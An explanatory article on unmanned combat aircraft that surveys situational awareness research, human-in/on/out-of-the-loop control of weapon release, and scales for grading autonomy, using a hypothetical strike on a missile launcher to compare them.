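# Autonomy, situational awareness and human control in unmanned combat aircraft

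## What unmanned combat aircraft are and what their operators must know

An unmanned combat aircraft carries weapons but no crew. People on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft direct it over radio or satellite links. How much of the flying and fighting they do themselves varies greatly between types of aircraft. The aircraft alone is called an unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV), while the aircraft together with its control station, data links and operators is called an unmanned combat air system (UCAS). The distinction matters because the knowledge needed for an attack is divided among the parts of the system.

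### From remote piloting to unmanned wingmen

The armed drones used in the wars of the past two decades are flown by crews on the ground. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven US aircraft in service since 2007, needs a pilot and a second airman who works the sensors and weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a team near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. That crew watches the target through infrared and daylight cameras and can mark it with a laser for a missile to follow. If the link fails, the Reaper flies by itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control, according to Bentley's *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2022).

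A Reaper and its crew technically count as an unmanned combat air system (UCAS). However, air forces mostly use the term for aircraft, usually jets, that operators direct but seldom steer. The operator specifies a task or a target, and software plans the route, flies the manoeuvres and operates the weapon.

In the late 1990s the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, imagined unmanned combat aircraft at their most autonomous. People would give guidance only from the highest level of command, and software would handle take-off, landing and unexpected events, and even decide when a mission was complete. The National Research Council's *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) approved of the direction, but many committee members thought this was too big a step. The review expected commanders to start by steering the aircraft remotely, then give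 it high-level orders to carry out by itself, and accept full autonomy only once experience had given them confidence.

Most unmanned combat aircraft flown since then fall in the middle of that path. Boeing's X-45A, a demonstrator started by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, first flew in May 2002. By August 2004, one pilot on the ground was controlling two of them at once. The Navy's X-47B landed on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush in July 2013. According to Naval Air Systems Command's *UCAS demo timeline*, it flew the approach autonomously while a mission operator aboard the ship directed it.

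Their successors are collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the current US name for unmanned combat aircraft that fly missions alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and it intends to field about 1,000 CCA in total, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032. Prototypes of both types have fired missiles in flight tests, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) notes similar firings in Turkey and Australia. Commanding CCA from a fighter affects the pilot's awareness because the pilot must also fly the fighter, whereas a Reaper crew has only one aircraft to think about.

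### One attack, step by step

In February 2005 the two X-45As flew a test that included nearly every step of an air attack. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight* reports that the pair took off, began a patrol and received an alert about an anti-aircraft site. Their software compared the two aircraft's positions, fuel and notional weapons and chose which one would attack. That aircraft changed course, the pilot on the ground consented, and the simulated strike went ahead. A second, disguised site then appeared, and the other X-45A destroyed it, also in simulation. The National Museum of the United States Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* states that the pilot checked the software's plan before the attack.

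Suppose the site had been real, a missile launcher and its radar at the edge of a town. The attack then breaks down into six steps: detect, identify, track, decide, release and assess. (US forces use a similar list, under the names find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.)

To *detect* the site, a person or machine has to learn that an object is there, where it is, and how old that information is. On a Reaper, a person usually does this by watching video. On a UCAS, the information may come from the aircraft's own sensors or from a message sent from elsewhere, as in the 2005 test. The operator can leave the search to software but still needs to know which area it has covered and what it tends to miss.

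*Identifying* the object is harder. The radar's signal may reveal its type, and software can compare the signal with a library of known signals faster than any person. But a match does not show whether the launcher is a decoy, whether friendly troops captured it that morning, or whether the building beside it is a clinic. Intelligence staff and commanders tend to have this information, and it helps only if it reaches whoever approves the attack.

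*Tracking* means following an object after it has been identified, so that the object attacked is the same one. If the launcher drives under a bridge and a lorry of the same size comes out, the track may jump to the lorry. Software does most of the tracking on a UCAS. The operator needs to know whether the track ever broke, which a steady symbol on a screen may not show.

The *decide* step contains two decisions, which the X-45A test separated. The software chose which aircraft should attack, based on position, fuel and weapons. The pilot on the ground decided whether to attack at all, which depends on the purpose of the mission, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to people nearby. To make that decision well, a pilot has to know both what the target has been identified as and the evidence for that identification.

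An earlier X-45A flight, in April 2004, illustrates *release*: the aircraft dropped a real but inert 250-pound guided bomb. DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) describes the human role as three commands: target confirmation, arm, and cleared to release. Under the operator's supervision, the aircraft then confirmed it was within range, opened its bay doors and released the bomb from 35,000 feet. The bomb landed within a few feet of the target. A fall from that height takes about 45 seconds even without air resistance, and a person on foot can cover some sixty metres in that time. The operator who clears a release therefore needs to know what will be at the target when the bomb arrives, but the screen shows only what is there at the moment of consent.

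Finally, somebody has to *assess* whether the weapon hit, whether the launcher still works and whether anyone else was harmed. A Reaper can circle while its crew keeps the camera on the site, but a fast jet may be miles away by then with no sensor pointing back. If nobody finds out what happened, commanders have to guess when deciding whether to attack again or send other aircraft past the site.

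### Situational awareness

The knowledge these steps require is usually called situational awareness, or SA. The standard account comes from the engineering psychologist Mica Endsley. Her *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) defines three levels of SA, each building on the one before: perceiving the things around oneself within some bounds of time and space, understanding what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future.

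Suppose a fighter pilot is leading two CCA. The display shows an aircraft 50 nautical miles ahead of one of them, closing at 1,000 knots. Noticing this, along with the CCA's remaining fuel and missiles, is level 1, perception. The pilot reaches level 2, comprehension, by working out from the aircraft's heading and radar signals that it is an enemy fighter and has detected the CCA. If the enemy's missiles have a range of 30 nautical miles, the CCA will be within range in 72 seconds. Predicting this is level 3, projection.

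A person can have the first level and fail at the second. Richard Pew's *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness* (1994) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who broke off a checklist when air traffic control interrupted them, and took off without setting the flaps. They had just received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft behaved oddly, they mistook the symptoms for windshear and responded to that, and the aircraft crashed. According to Pew, it could have got airborne even with the flaps wrong if the crew had understood what was happening.

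Endsley's military example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew believed that a hostile aircraft was approaching, and they responded as they were meant to respond to one, by warning it and then firing when it ignored the warning. Endsley therefore attributes the error to their awareness, not their choice of action. The case matters for unmanned aircraft because a rule that a person must approve every shot would have changed nothing aboard the Vincennes, where people did approve the shot.

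Some evidence suggests that assessing a situation is hard to separate from deciding what to do about it. Endsley draws on Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who seldom compared options. They usually recognised the kind of fire they faced and knew from that how to respond. If air combat works the same way, labelling a contact "hostile" is already much of the decision, and on a UCAS, software may do the labelling. The parallel is loose, though, because fire commanders assess the scene from their own experience, whereas a UCAS operator may receive the classification ready-made.

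Pew reports that John Flach questioned whether SA deserved to be a concept at all, comparing it to the emperor's new clothes. Flach argued that there may be no general ability called awareness, and that what researchers really want is good performance. Pew takes a middle view, that some general skills may exist but nobody can define SA without first specifying what a particular situation requires a person to know. That seems right for combat aircraft, and it makes the concept more useful. Whether an operator "has SA" is too vague to test, but one can test whether the operator of this attack knew that the track had broken.

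The aircraft's sensors and software store the positions, classifications and predicted paths of objects, which correspond roughly to Endsley's levels of situational awareness. This information can be called machine awareness, and it may differ from the operator's understanding. For example, the software may label a launcher "confirmed" based on one radar signal, while the operator takes the word to mean that somebody has looked at it.

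### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when an aircraft is about to release a weapon. With a *human in the loop*, the aircraft cannot release a weapon until a person has approved that attack. Both X-45A tests worked this way. This is also the declared rule for CCA. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, says that the aircraft can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible because the person decides whether to fire and the aircraft then carries out that decision.

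The first CCA missile shot, in July 2026, suggests how little the operator may have to do. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense that the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The target existed only as data, so the test showed that an order was transmitted correctly from the operator to the missile, but not whether an operator would have noticed a wrong target.

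If the attack on the missile site is run with a *human on the loop*, the aircraft finds the launcher, classifies it and begins its run, and the operator's display gives the operator, say, twenty seconds to call it off. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead. The operator needs the same knowledge as before but has to notice, understand and act within that time, and may be busy with something else when it starts. Endsley warned in 1994 that people who no longer work actively with information are less likely to stay aware of it.

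With a *human out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene in time. For example, a planner might enter a search area and a type of radar before take-off. If the enemy then jams the data link, the aircraft attacks any matching radar it finds there, based on what the planner knew hours earlier. A person watching the attack is also out of the loop if the pictures arrive too late to act on.

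All three phrases concern only the decision to use the weapon. An aircraft can take off, navigate and land by itself and still have a human in the loop for every shot. Engineers use autonomy levels, which are grades on a scale, to describe how the other decisions are divided between person and machine. Similar phrases also have other meanings. The National Research Council wrote of humans "in the control loop" and meant people steering the aircraft remotely. A *human-in-the-loop simulation* is a trial in which real people operate simulated systems, and the simulated weapon may be one that fires without human approval.

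Diplomats and campaigners have called for meaningful human control, which requires more than having a person press the button. People should have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon for its use of force to be their own decision, though exactly what that takes is disputed. Such control requires awareness, because an operator who approves the strike on the launcher without understanding what the target is, or what is next to it, has only nominal control.

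## How autonomy is graded and what the grades leave out

Engineers have graded autonomy on numbered scales since the 1970s, and different scales often give the same machine different grades. Some measure how much of the work a person still does, while others measure how difficult a job the machine can do alone.

An aircraft hunting for the missile launcher described earlier can be used to compare the scales. It flies to the area, searches and identifies the launcher without help, but an operator must approve the attack. Manufacturers advertise much the same arrangement today. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a team of drones that finds a target, works out the safest route, selects which drone should strike and then waits for a human decision. The scales' designers never graded the launcher-hunting aircraft, so placing it on their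 scales takes some interpretation.

### Grading what is left to the person

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. An operator who steers a vehicle three kilometres away by acoustic link therefore waits at least four seconds to see the effect of a command, which is a good reason to leave some of the work to a computer on board. The ten levels describe how much:

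1. The person does the whole job, up to handing the computer a decision to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
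7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The search aircraft is at level 5 when it fires. If the operator instead had twenty seconds to call off the attack, it would be at level 6. That one step moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. The two steps from level 7 to level 9 change only the reporting, which cannot save anyone once the bomb has landed. The numbers rank the levels but do not measure how much they differ.

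Level 5 also describes only the shot. The aircraft's search is at level 7, because it searches by itself and reports what it finds. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this problem by splitting a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action.

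The model uses a slightly reworded version of the ten levels for decisions and a range from low to high for the other functions. In acquisition, pointing a sensor is a low level of automation, while filtering out part of what the sensor detects is a high one. In analysis, projecting a track forward is low and combining several measurements into one value is high. The level of action depends on how much of the physical work the machine does.

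On the search aircraft, acquisition is highly automated because the operator sees the launcher but not the dozens of objects the software rejected. Analysis is also highly automated, because the software reduces a radar signal, a shape and a position to the single word "launcher", which is all the operator receives. The decision is at level 5. Action is highly automated because, after approval, the aircraft flies the attack run and releases the bomb by itself, as the X-45A did in 2004.

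This is far more informative than a bare 5. If recognising a situation is most of deciding what to do, as Klein's study of fire commanders suggests, then an operator who approves an attack on something already labelled a "launcher" decides less than level 5 implies. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on the person, such as workload, awareness and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors. They accepted high levels for gathering and analysing information if the automation was reliable, but preferred lower ones for risky decisions. That reliability is hard to count on when an enemy uses decoys.

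British defence researchers devised a scale that puts more weight on permission. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which came out of a Ministry of Defence project on computer assistance for pilots of crewed fast jets. It has six levels:

| PACT level | Computer | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Does nothing | Does everything |
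| 1, At Call | Advises if the pilot asks | Decides and acts |
| 2, Advisory | Offers advice | Accepts the advice or not, and acts |
| 3, In Support | Offers advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Authorises the action |
| 4, Direct Support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can veto |
| 5, Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

The pilot sets a level for each task in what Taylor and colleagues call a contract. In their example, the release of chaff, material that confuses enemy radar, is at level 5 by default. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the level can drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The computer may therefore change the level in flight, but only under rules the pilot accepted beforehand.

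The search aircraft would be at level 5 for flying and searching and at level 3 for firing. Firing would rise to level 4 if the aircraft fired unless a human vetoed it within twenty seconds. PACT has no level for a human out of the loop, because the pilot can interrupt even at level 5. That is reasonable for a pilot in a cockpit, but the scale does not cover an unmanned aircraft that goes on to attack after losing its data link.

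PACT also grades an operator's right to veto an action, but not their ability to use that right. If a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, the plan of Taylor and colleagues raises flight control to level 4, and the computer recovers the aircraft unless the pilot revokes the action. An unconscious pilot will not revoke it, which is what the designers want in this case. But an operator who is busy with a second aircraft may be equally unable to stop an attack, and the weapon would still be at level 4. The project demonstrated a prototype, and the paper describes an imagined mission. These are fair evidence that engineers can build such a system, but weak evidence that pilots do better with it.

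### Grading what the machine can do

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) scores a system on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Huang and colleagues explain that a scale should cover more than human involvement, because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle but is not highly autonomous. ALFUS grew out of 17 workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored, and its first application was the Army's planned family of robots.

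Each axis runs from 0 to 10, with reference descriptions for scores along it. At 0 on the human independence axis, a person steers by remote control. At 1, the person makes decisions, supplies waypoints and interacts with the machine 66 to 95 percent of the time. At 4, the person approves decisions, sets tactical goals and interacts with the machine 36 to 65 percent of the time. At 7, people receive information from the machine, set strategic goals and interact with it 6 to 35 percent of the time. At 10, human interaction approaches zero.

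The search aircraft fits two of these descriptions. Its need for approval suggests level 4. But if it patrols for four hours and finds one launcher, and the operator spends two minutes on the request, the operator is involved for only 0.8 percent of the mission, well below the range for level 7. On this axis, a person's authority and working time decrease together, but this aircraft's operator keeps the authority to approve the request while spending little time on the mission.

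Mission complexity includes time limits, rules of engagement, cooperation with other machines, and the machine's own situational awareness, which is graded on Endsley's three levels.

Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would meet its objectives. The ratio is 1 in the middle of a flat, empty field, where every move is acceptable, and infinite where no move works. Jamming, decoys and enemy fire also count as part of the environment. The same search aircraft, with the same software and operator, would therefore score higher at the edge of a town than over open desert.

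To get from these descriptions to a number, an evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, scores each one on several metrics and averages the results upwards. In the framework's example, a subtask has a 6 with a weight of 1 and an 8 with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The weighted sum of the scores is divided by the number of metrics, not by the total weight, so two perfect tens with weights totalling 2.2 would come to 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues leave the rules for weighting open and for now allow only weights of zero and one.

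Averages can also hide a critical weakness. A machine with poor perception cannot carry out complex tactics however well it plans, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the perception and planning scores in such cases. They are also wary of combining the three axes into one score. A machine that scores 5 on all three has the same total as one that scores 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for independence, though the second machine does a much simpler job with much less help. Workshop participants generally thought that a single figure oversimplifies autonomy.

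Bruce Clough's scale for unmanned aircraft rates autonomy with a single number. Clough worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where a team took on the problem of measuring autonomy in 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002) sets out levels from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, a fully autonomous one. A chart describes each level under the headings observe, orient, decide and act, which come from the fighter pilot John Boyd's theory of how people make decisions in combat.

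The "observe" column makes the aircraft's awareness part of its grade. At level 1, the aircraft senses little more than its own motion and position, and follows a plan loaded before take-off. By level 4, it receives data from friendly aircraft and changes its own route when something unexpected happens. At levels 5 and 6, it detects other aircraft with its own sensors and works as part of a group. At level 7, it keeps a history of what it has tracked and predicts movements over a short period. At level 8, it infers what nearby friends and enemies intend, and can choose targets that nobody assigned to it.

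The search aircraft matches no single row of the chart. It senses an enemy at long range, as at level 6, but works alone, as at level 4, and the chart lists automatic target recognition only at level 8. A grade between 4 and 6 seems fair. The operator's approval hardly affects the grade, because the chart describes how much supervision a mission needs in general and has no separate entry for permission to fire.

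### The same aircraft on every scale

The table shows the aircraft's autonomy grade, and what happens to that grade if the operator no longer has to approve an attack but has twenty seconds to veto it.

| Scale | Operator must approve | Operator can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1–10) | 5 for firing | 6 for firing |
| Four functions | Decision 5, the others high | Decision 6, the others high |
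| PACT (0–5) | Firing 3, flying and searching 5 | Firing 4, flying and searching 5 |
| ALFUS, human independence (0–10) | 4 by role, above 7 by time | About 7 by role, above 7 by time |
| Clough (0–10) | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |

Removing the need for approval is probably the most important change anyone could make to this aircraft, but it does not change the grade on Clough's scale. If approval is still required but a second aircraft is added, and the pair agree on which of them attacks, as the two X-45As did in 2005, the grade rises on Clough's scale, where cooperation starts at level 5. The mission complexity score in ALFUS also rises, while the grade for firing stays the same on the ten levels and on PACT.

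Different scales can rank the same two weapons in opposite orders. *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016) mentions Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that in one mode fires automatically at incoming missiles within seconds of detecting them. Phalanx ranks above the search aircraft on the ten-level scale because nobody approves the individual shot, but it ranks far lower on task difficulty, since a missile speeding towards a ship is much easier to recognise than a launcher hidden in a town.

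An autonomy level can therefore mislead a buyer badly if its scale isn't named. On the ten-level scale, a "level 6" aircraft fires unless somebody stops it, while on Clough's scale it cooperates with other aircraft and an operator may still approve every shot.

All five scales also leave out the quality of the operator's approval. An operator who studies the launcher for ten minutes, with fresh pictures and a note from intelligence staff about the clinic next door, is at level 5, and so is one who has eight aircraft to watch and presses the button after three seconds. ALFUS lists the operator's workload as a metric, but Huang and colleagues had no settled way to measure it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey later proposed levels that apply only to control over attacks and take account of whether the operator deliberates. None of these grades defines the awareness a person needs at each level.

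### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, completed a study of autonomy for the deputy secretary of defense. The board reviewed Pentagon-funded work on levels of autonomy, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, concludes that the levels were not much help to designers. They focus attention on the computer, when designers mostly need to know how the computer and the operator will work together. They also give the impression that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

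Assigning the search aircraft a single level of autonomy is unrealistic, because the level changes during a flight and differs between functions. On the way out, the aircraft may navigate with nobody watching. When it finds the launcher, it has to wait for a person to decide whether to attack. If the link then fails, it may fly home by itself with its weapons locked. While the operator considers the attack, the aircraft is also avoiding other traffic without human approval, so it is operating at two levels at once.

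The board wanted the Pentagon to stop debating levels and instead ask which decisions belong to the operator of one aircraft and which to the mission commander, how the division of work shifts between phases of the mission, and what designers give up in return for a system's strengths. For instance, software may plan very efficiently for expected conditions but handle surprises badly.

The objection is strongest against a scale like Clough's, which gives the whole aircraft one grade. It is weaker against ALFUS because Huang and colleagues had already distinguished an aircraft's nominal level from its level at a given moment, though they had not settled how to use the distinction. It largely does not apply to PACT, which grades tasks and lets the grades change in flight. The four-function model also allows several levels at once.

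Researchers had applied this approach to unmanned aircraft well before the board reported. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a prototype station for controlling several aircraft. The station drew on experience from J-UCAS, the programme that flew the X-45A, and has separate levels of autonomy for four of the operator's tasks: allocating work among the aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. A designer could fully automate route planning and still require approval for every weapon.

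Grading by function answers the complaint that one system has many levels, but it does less for the complaint about teamwork. Four functions with ten levels each would allow 10,000 combinations, and a designer can't tell from the grades which of them a tired operator can manage. The grades also leave out how one function affects another, such as how a confident label from the analysis software may sway the person who makes the decision. Function-by-function levels work well for recording who may do what, but finding out whether the arrangement is any good requires testing it with people.

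The dispute continued after 2012. *Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020) called "levels of autonomy" an unsound term, and the field still had no agreed definition of autonomy. Numbered levels also encourage the idea that higher is better. Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue in a chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, that many tasks do not call for high autonomy and that combining human and automatic control gives the best results.

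### How air forces use levels now

Air forces still use levels of autonomy, but they increasingly assign them to individual functions. Under a U.S. Air Force plan for "flexible autonomy", airmen and machines would pass control of tasks, and sometimes of whole vehicles, back and forth. Some functions would be fully manual, some would offer recommendations, and some would run under the supervision of a human on the loop.

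The Pentagon's established categories for unmanned aircraft do not help grade autonomy, because they are based on size, weight and altitude, as Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) proposed that the Air Force sort functions into three groups, with levels from 1 to 5. Core functions keep the aircraft flying and navigating, mission functions run the sensors and release weapons, and teaming functions coordinate it with other aircraft. This scheme suits collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), whose value depends on teaming. But it puts searching and shooting in the same group, though they need very different levels on a search aircraft. A single grade for that group would hide the most important approval, the one to release weapons.

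*Beyond the buzzwords* (Joyce, 2025), written for the Royal Australian Air Force, distinguishes automation, in which a machine follows a script such as "if X happens, do Y", from autonomy, in which it works out for itself how to reach a goal in a complex environment. By this standard, the Reaper is remotely controlled, and Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, is semi-autonomous, or Level 4. At Level 5, the top level, the aircraft chooses its flight path and its targets and attacks them without human intervention. Joyce takes this level from a body of civil aviation regulators and applies it to weapons as well as flight.

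Joyce describes the Ghost Bat, the American CCA and Turkey's Kızılelma as "human-on-the-loop" systems, meaning that a mission commander directs the team while the aircraft fly themselves. Joyce adds that the aircraft cannot yet make lethal decisions independently, so a human is still in the loop for the decision to fire. The apparent conflict with the US rule that only a person may decide to release a CCA's weapon is mostly one of wording, because "human-on-the-loop" usually means that an aircraft may fire unless somebody objects.

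Joyce thinks full autonomy will probably not arrive until the 2040s because of costs, law, trust and the slow pace of military software. He compares it with driverless cars, which took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to taxis in Arizona in 2020. The forecast is plausible for an affordable aircraft that can handle a whole air battle by itself. But Level 5 also depends on whether a person takes part in the decision to attack, and even a simple machine can attack without one. The radar-hunting aircraft described earlier, which attacks any match in its search area, would need only a signal library, a map and a commander willing to send it.

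## Theory: how the awareness needed changes as autonomy rises

An autonomy level shows who makes a decision, but not what that person or machine must know to make it well. A pilot steering an aircraft by remote control must know its height and speed, while an operator who only approves its attacks can leave both to the software. For flying and navigation, it is roughly true that each rise in autonomy moves some of the need for awareness from the human to the machine. This is much more doubtful for weapons, because a person who keeps the authority to attack also keeps most of the need to understand the attack.

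### Moving awareness into the aircraft

Most research on situational awareness (SA) concerns people. In *The inherent components of unmanned vehicle situation awareness*, Freedman and Adams (2007) asked instead what an unmanned vehicle would need to have SA of its own, taking the components from the human definition. They hypothesised that vehicles with SA would cope better with changing situations and be easier for people to work with.

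In a separate paper that year, Julie Adams linked the idea to autonomy levels. According to Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, the result is that the vehicle's awareness rises with autonomy and the human's falls. At the lowest level, the human has full control and all the responsibility for awareness. At the highest level, the vehicle needs a great deal of awareness to complete the mission safely, and the human may not need much.

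Nguyen and colleagues use Endsley's three levels of SA to explain why a machine might do well. In perception, it can store everything it observes during a mission, and its sensors work in the dark. In comprehension, one vehicle can copy what it has learned to another, so no vehicle in a fleet has to be inexperienced. In projection, people predict poorly when busy or stressed, and more computing power can overcome that limit.

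These advantages are real, but they are mostly in storage and speed. A complete record of radar signals does not show which signal matters. If a fleet shares its learning and one aircraft learns to label a certain kind of lorry as a missile launcher, every aircraft will make the same mistake.

The falling slope also mixes the claim that people *need* less awareness as autonomy rises with the claim that they *have* less. *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu, 2021) summarises the proposal as the first claim. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that awareness can fall as autonomy rises, but this supports only the second. The fall is harmless if operators need less awareness, but dangerous if they need as much as before.

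In some cases the need does disappear. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Mica Endsley issued as the service's chief scientist, gives the example of an F-16 fighter system that prevents collisions with the ground. It continuously projects escape paths, takes control at the last instant, pulls the aircraft away and hands control back. The pilot may be unaware that the ground is close. This works because the computer has all the information the decision requires, and because nobody ever wants to hit the ground. An attack on the missile launcher meets neither condition, because it depends on facts that only intelligence staff may have and on the commander's purpose.

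### Awareness from a network

The question matters most for winning control of the air, the hardest mission proposed for unmanned combat aircraft. A force with control of the air can use the sky for its own operations and stop the enemy from doing so. Wills (2011), in *The Utility of Unmanned Combat Air Systems in Gaining Control*, observed that developers were concentrating on reconnaissance, finding targets and suppressing air defences. If an unmanned combat air system (UCAS) could not control the airspace it flew in, and nothing else could, crewed fighters would have to protect it. Wills thought this would largely defeat the purpose of using unmanned aircraft.

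Wills believed that a UCAS could win control of the air in 2040, but only if planners treated it as part of a "system of systems" that contributes to situational awareness, which Wills considered arguably the most critical component of warfare. For example, an aircraft might keep its own radar off to avoid detection and rely instead on data from a fighter's radar, a satellite and a ground station.

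Wills's *Overview* (2015), a chapter of the book *Unmanned Combat Air Systems in Future Warfare*, lists possible missions ranging from refuelling other aircraft to offensive and defensive air combat. Wills expected lower costs and long endurance to be the main reasons for using UCAS, since human endurance has historically limited fighter sorties to about ten hours. Long endurance makes awareness harder to maintain, because an aircraft that stays up for twenty hours outlasts its operator's shift, and the next operator has to take over an understanding of the situation that the first one built up gradually.

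Wills's argument adds a third place for awareness, the network, which can hold information that neither the aircraft nor the operator has. But the network has to keep working under jamming and deliver the information to whoever needs it. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre reviews ways of sharing and processing data for remote autonomous systems. It notes that these methods have limitations in remote and challenging environments, and that there has been little research on scaling them up.

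Getting information to the person who needs it is the less obvious problem. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses Endsley's definition of team situational awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. By that standard, a team fails if an analyst knows about the clinic beside the launcher but the operator approving the attack does not.

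### What authority over weapons adds

In the early 2000s, much of the research on unmanned combat aircraft aimed to make them as autonomous as possible. White (2003), of the British defence research company QinetiQ, warned in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* against forgetting that human operators would remain in control to some degree. A NATO task group took a similar view of unmanned military vehicles in general. In their introduction to its work, Reising and Taylor wrote that there are "no truly uninhabited systems", because operators will always be in the loop in some way.

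White argued that the division of decisions between the operator and the aircraft depends on political constraints as well as on how intelligent the system is. That division determines what information they must exchange and how. This weakens the link Adams proposed between autonomy and awareness. Two governments could buy the same aircraft, and one could require approval for every shot while the other let the aircraft choose targets within a set area. Their operators would need to know very different things.

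White also wanted the operator to be the system's partner, not merely "a command source and an information sink". An operator who only sends orders and receives reports has no good way to find out why the aircraft selected a particular launcher. A partner could ask what the identification is based on, supply facts the aircraft lacks, and change how much the aircraft does by itself. White thought this partnership had particular implications for authorising weapons release and would require an interface with variable autonomy.

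QinetiQ developed such an interface. According to FlightGlobal, the company's researcher Platts thought a person could feasibly decide target by target when one crewed aircraft flies with one unmanned aircraft. With many aircraft, the person has to make a more general decision, which is then divided among the aircraft. QinetiQ used software agents to interpret that decision consistently across the formation. The operator therefore also has to understand how the agents interpret orders. If the order is to suppress the air defences in a valley, for example, the operator has to know whether the agents will include a radar parked beside a clinic.

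Endsley's later *Autonomous Horizons* makes the objection more precise by arguing that people responsible for the use of force need a high degree of SA about both the environment and the system. Greater autonomy does not reduce the need for SA about the environment as long as a person still has to judge the attack. It increases the need for SA about the system, because a simple remotely piloted aircraft has little software whose behaviour anyone has to understand.

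The U.S. Air Force report lists questions that operators should be able to answer about an autonomous system. In the case of the launcher, they might look like this:

- *Is the system working properly?* One of its cameras may have failed.
- *Is it getting good data?* Its library of radar signals may be a year old.
- *Is it operating within the situations it can handle?* Its developers may have tested it only in open desert.
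- *Will its actions meet the goal?* The commander may want the radar silent for an hour, which does not require destroying it.
- *How much confidence does it deserve?* That depends on the other four answers.

The machine also needs information about the person. *Autonomous Horizons* gives the example of a pilot who wants to abandon a landing while the automation is still trying to land. Endsley's remedy is shared SA, in which the person and the machine have the same understanding of the parts of the situation that both need. This is a fairly modest demand, because it excludes information that only one of them needs, such as the pressure in a fuel pump or the cause of the war. Both do need to know which launcher the attack is aimed at and whether the person has withdrawn approval.

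*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) predicts that the need for shared situational awareness will increase as AI becomes more capable, because people will expect more teamwork from it. This is nearly the opposite of the view that the awareness needed falls as autonomy rises.

Meanwhile, operators' actual awareness tends to fall. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls this the automation conundrum and argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over when needed. Reliability is desirable, but it worsens the problem because someone who has watched an aircraft identify 200 launchers correctly has little reason to examine the next one closely.

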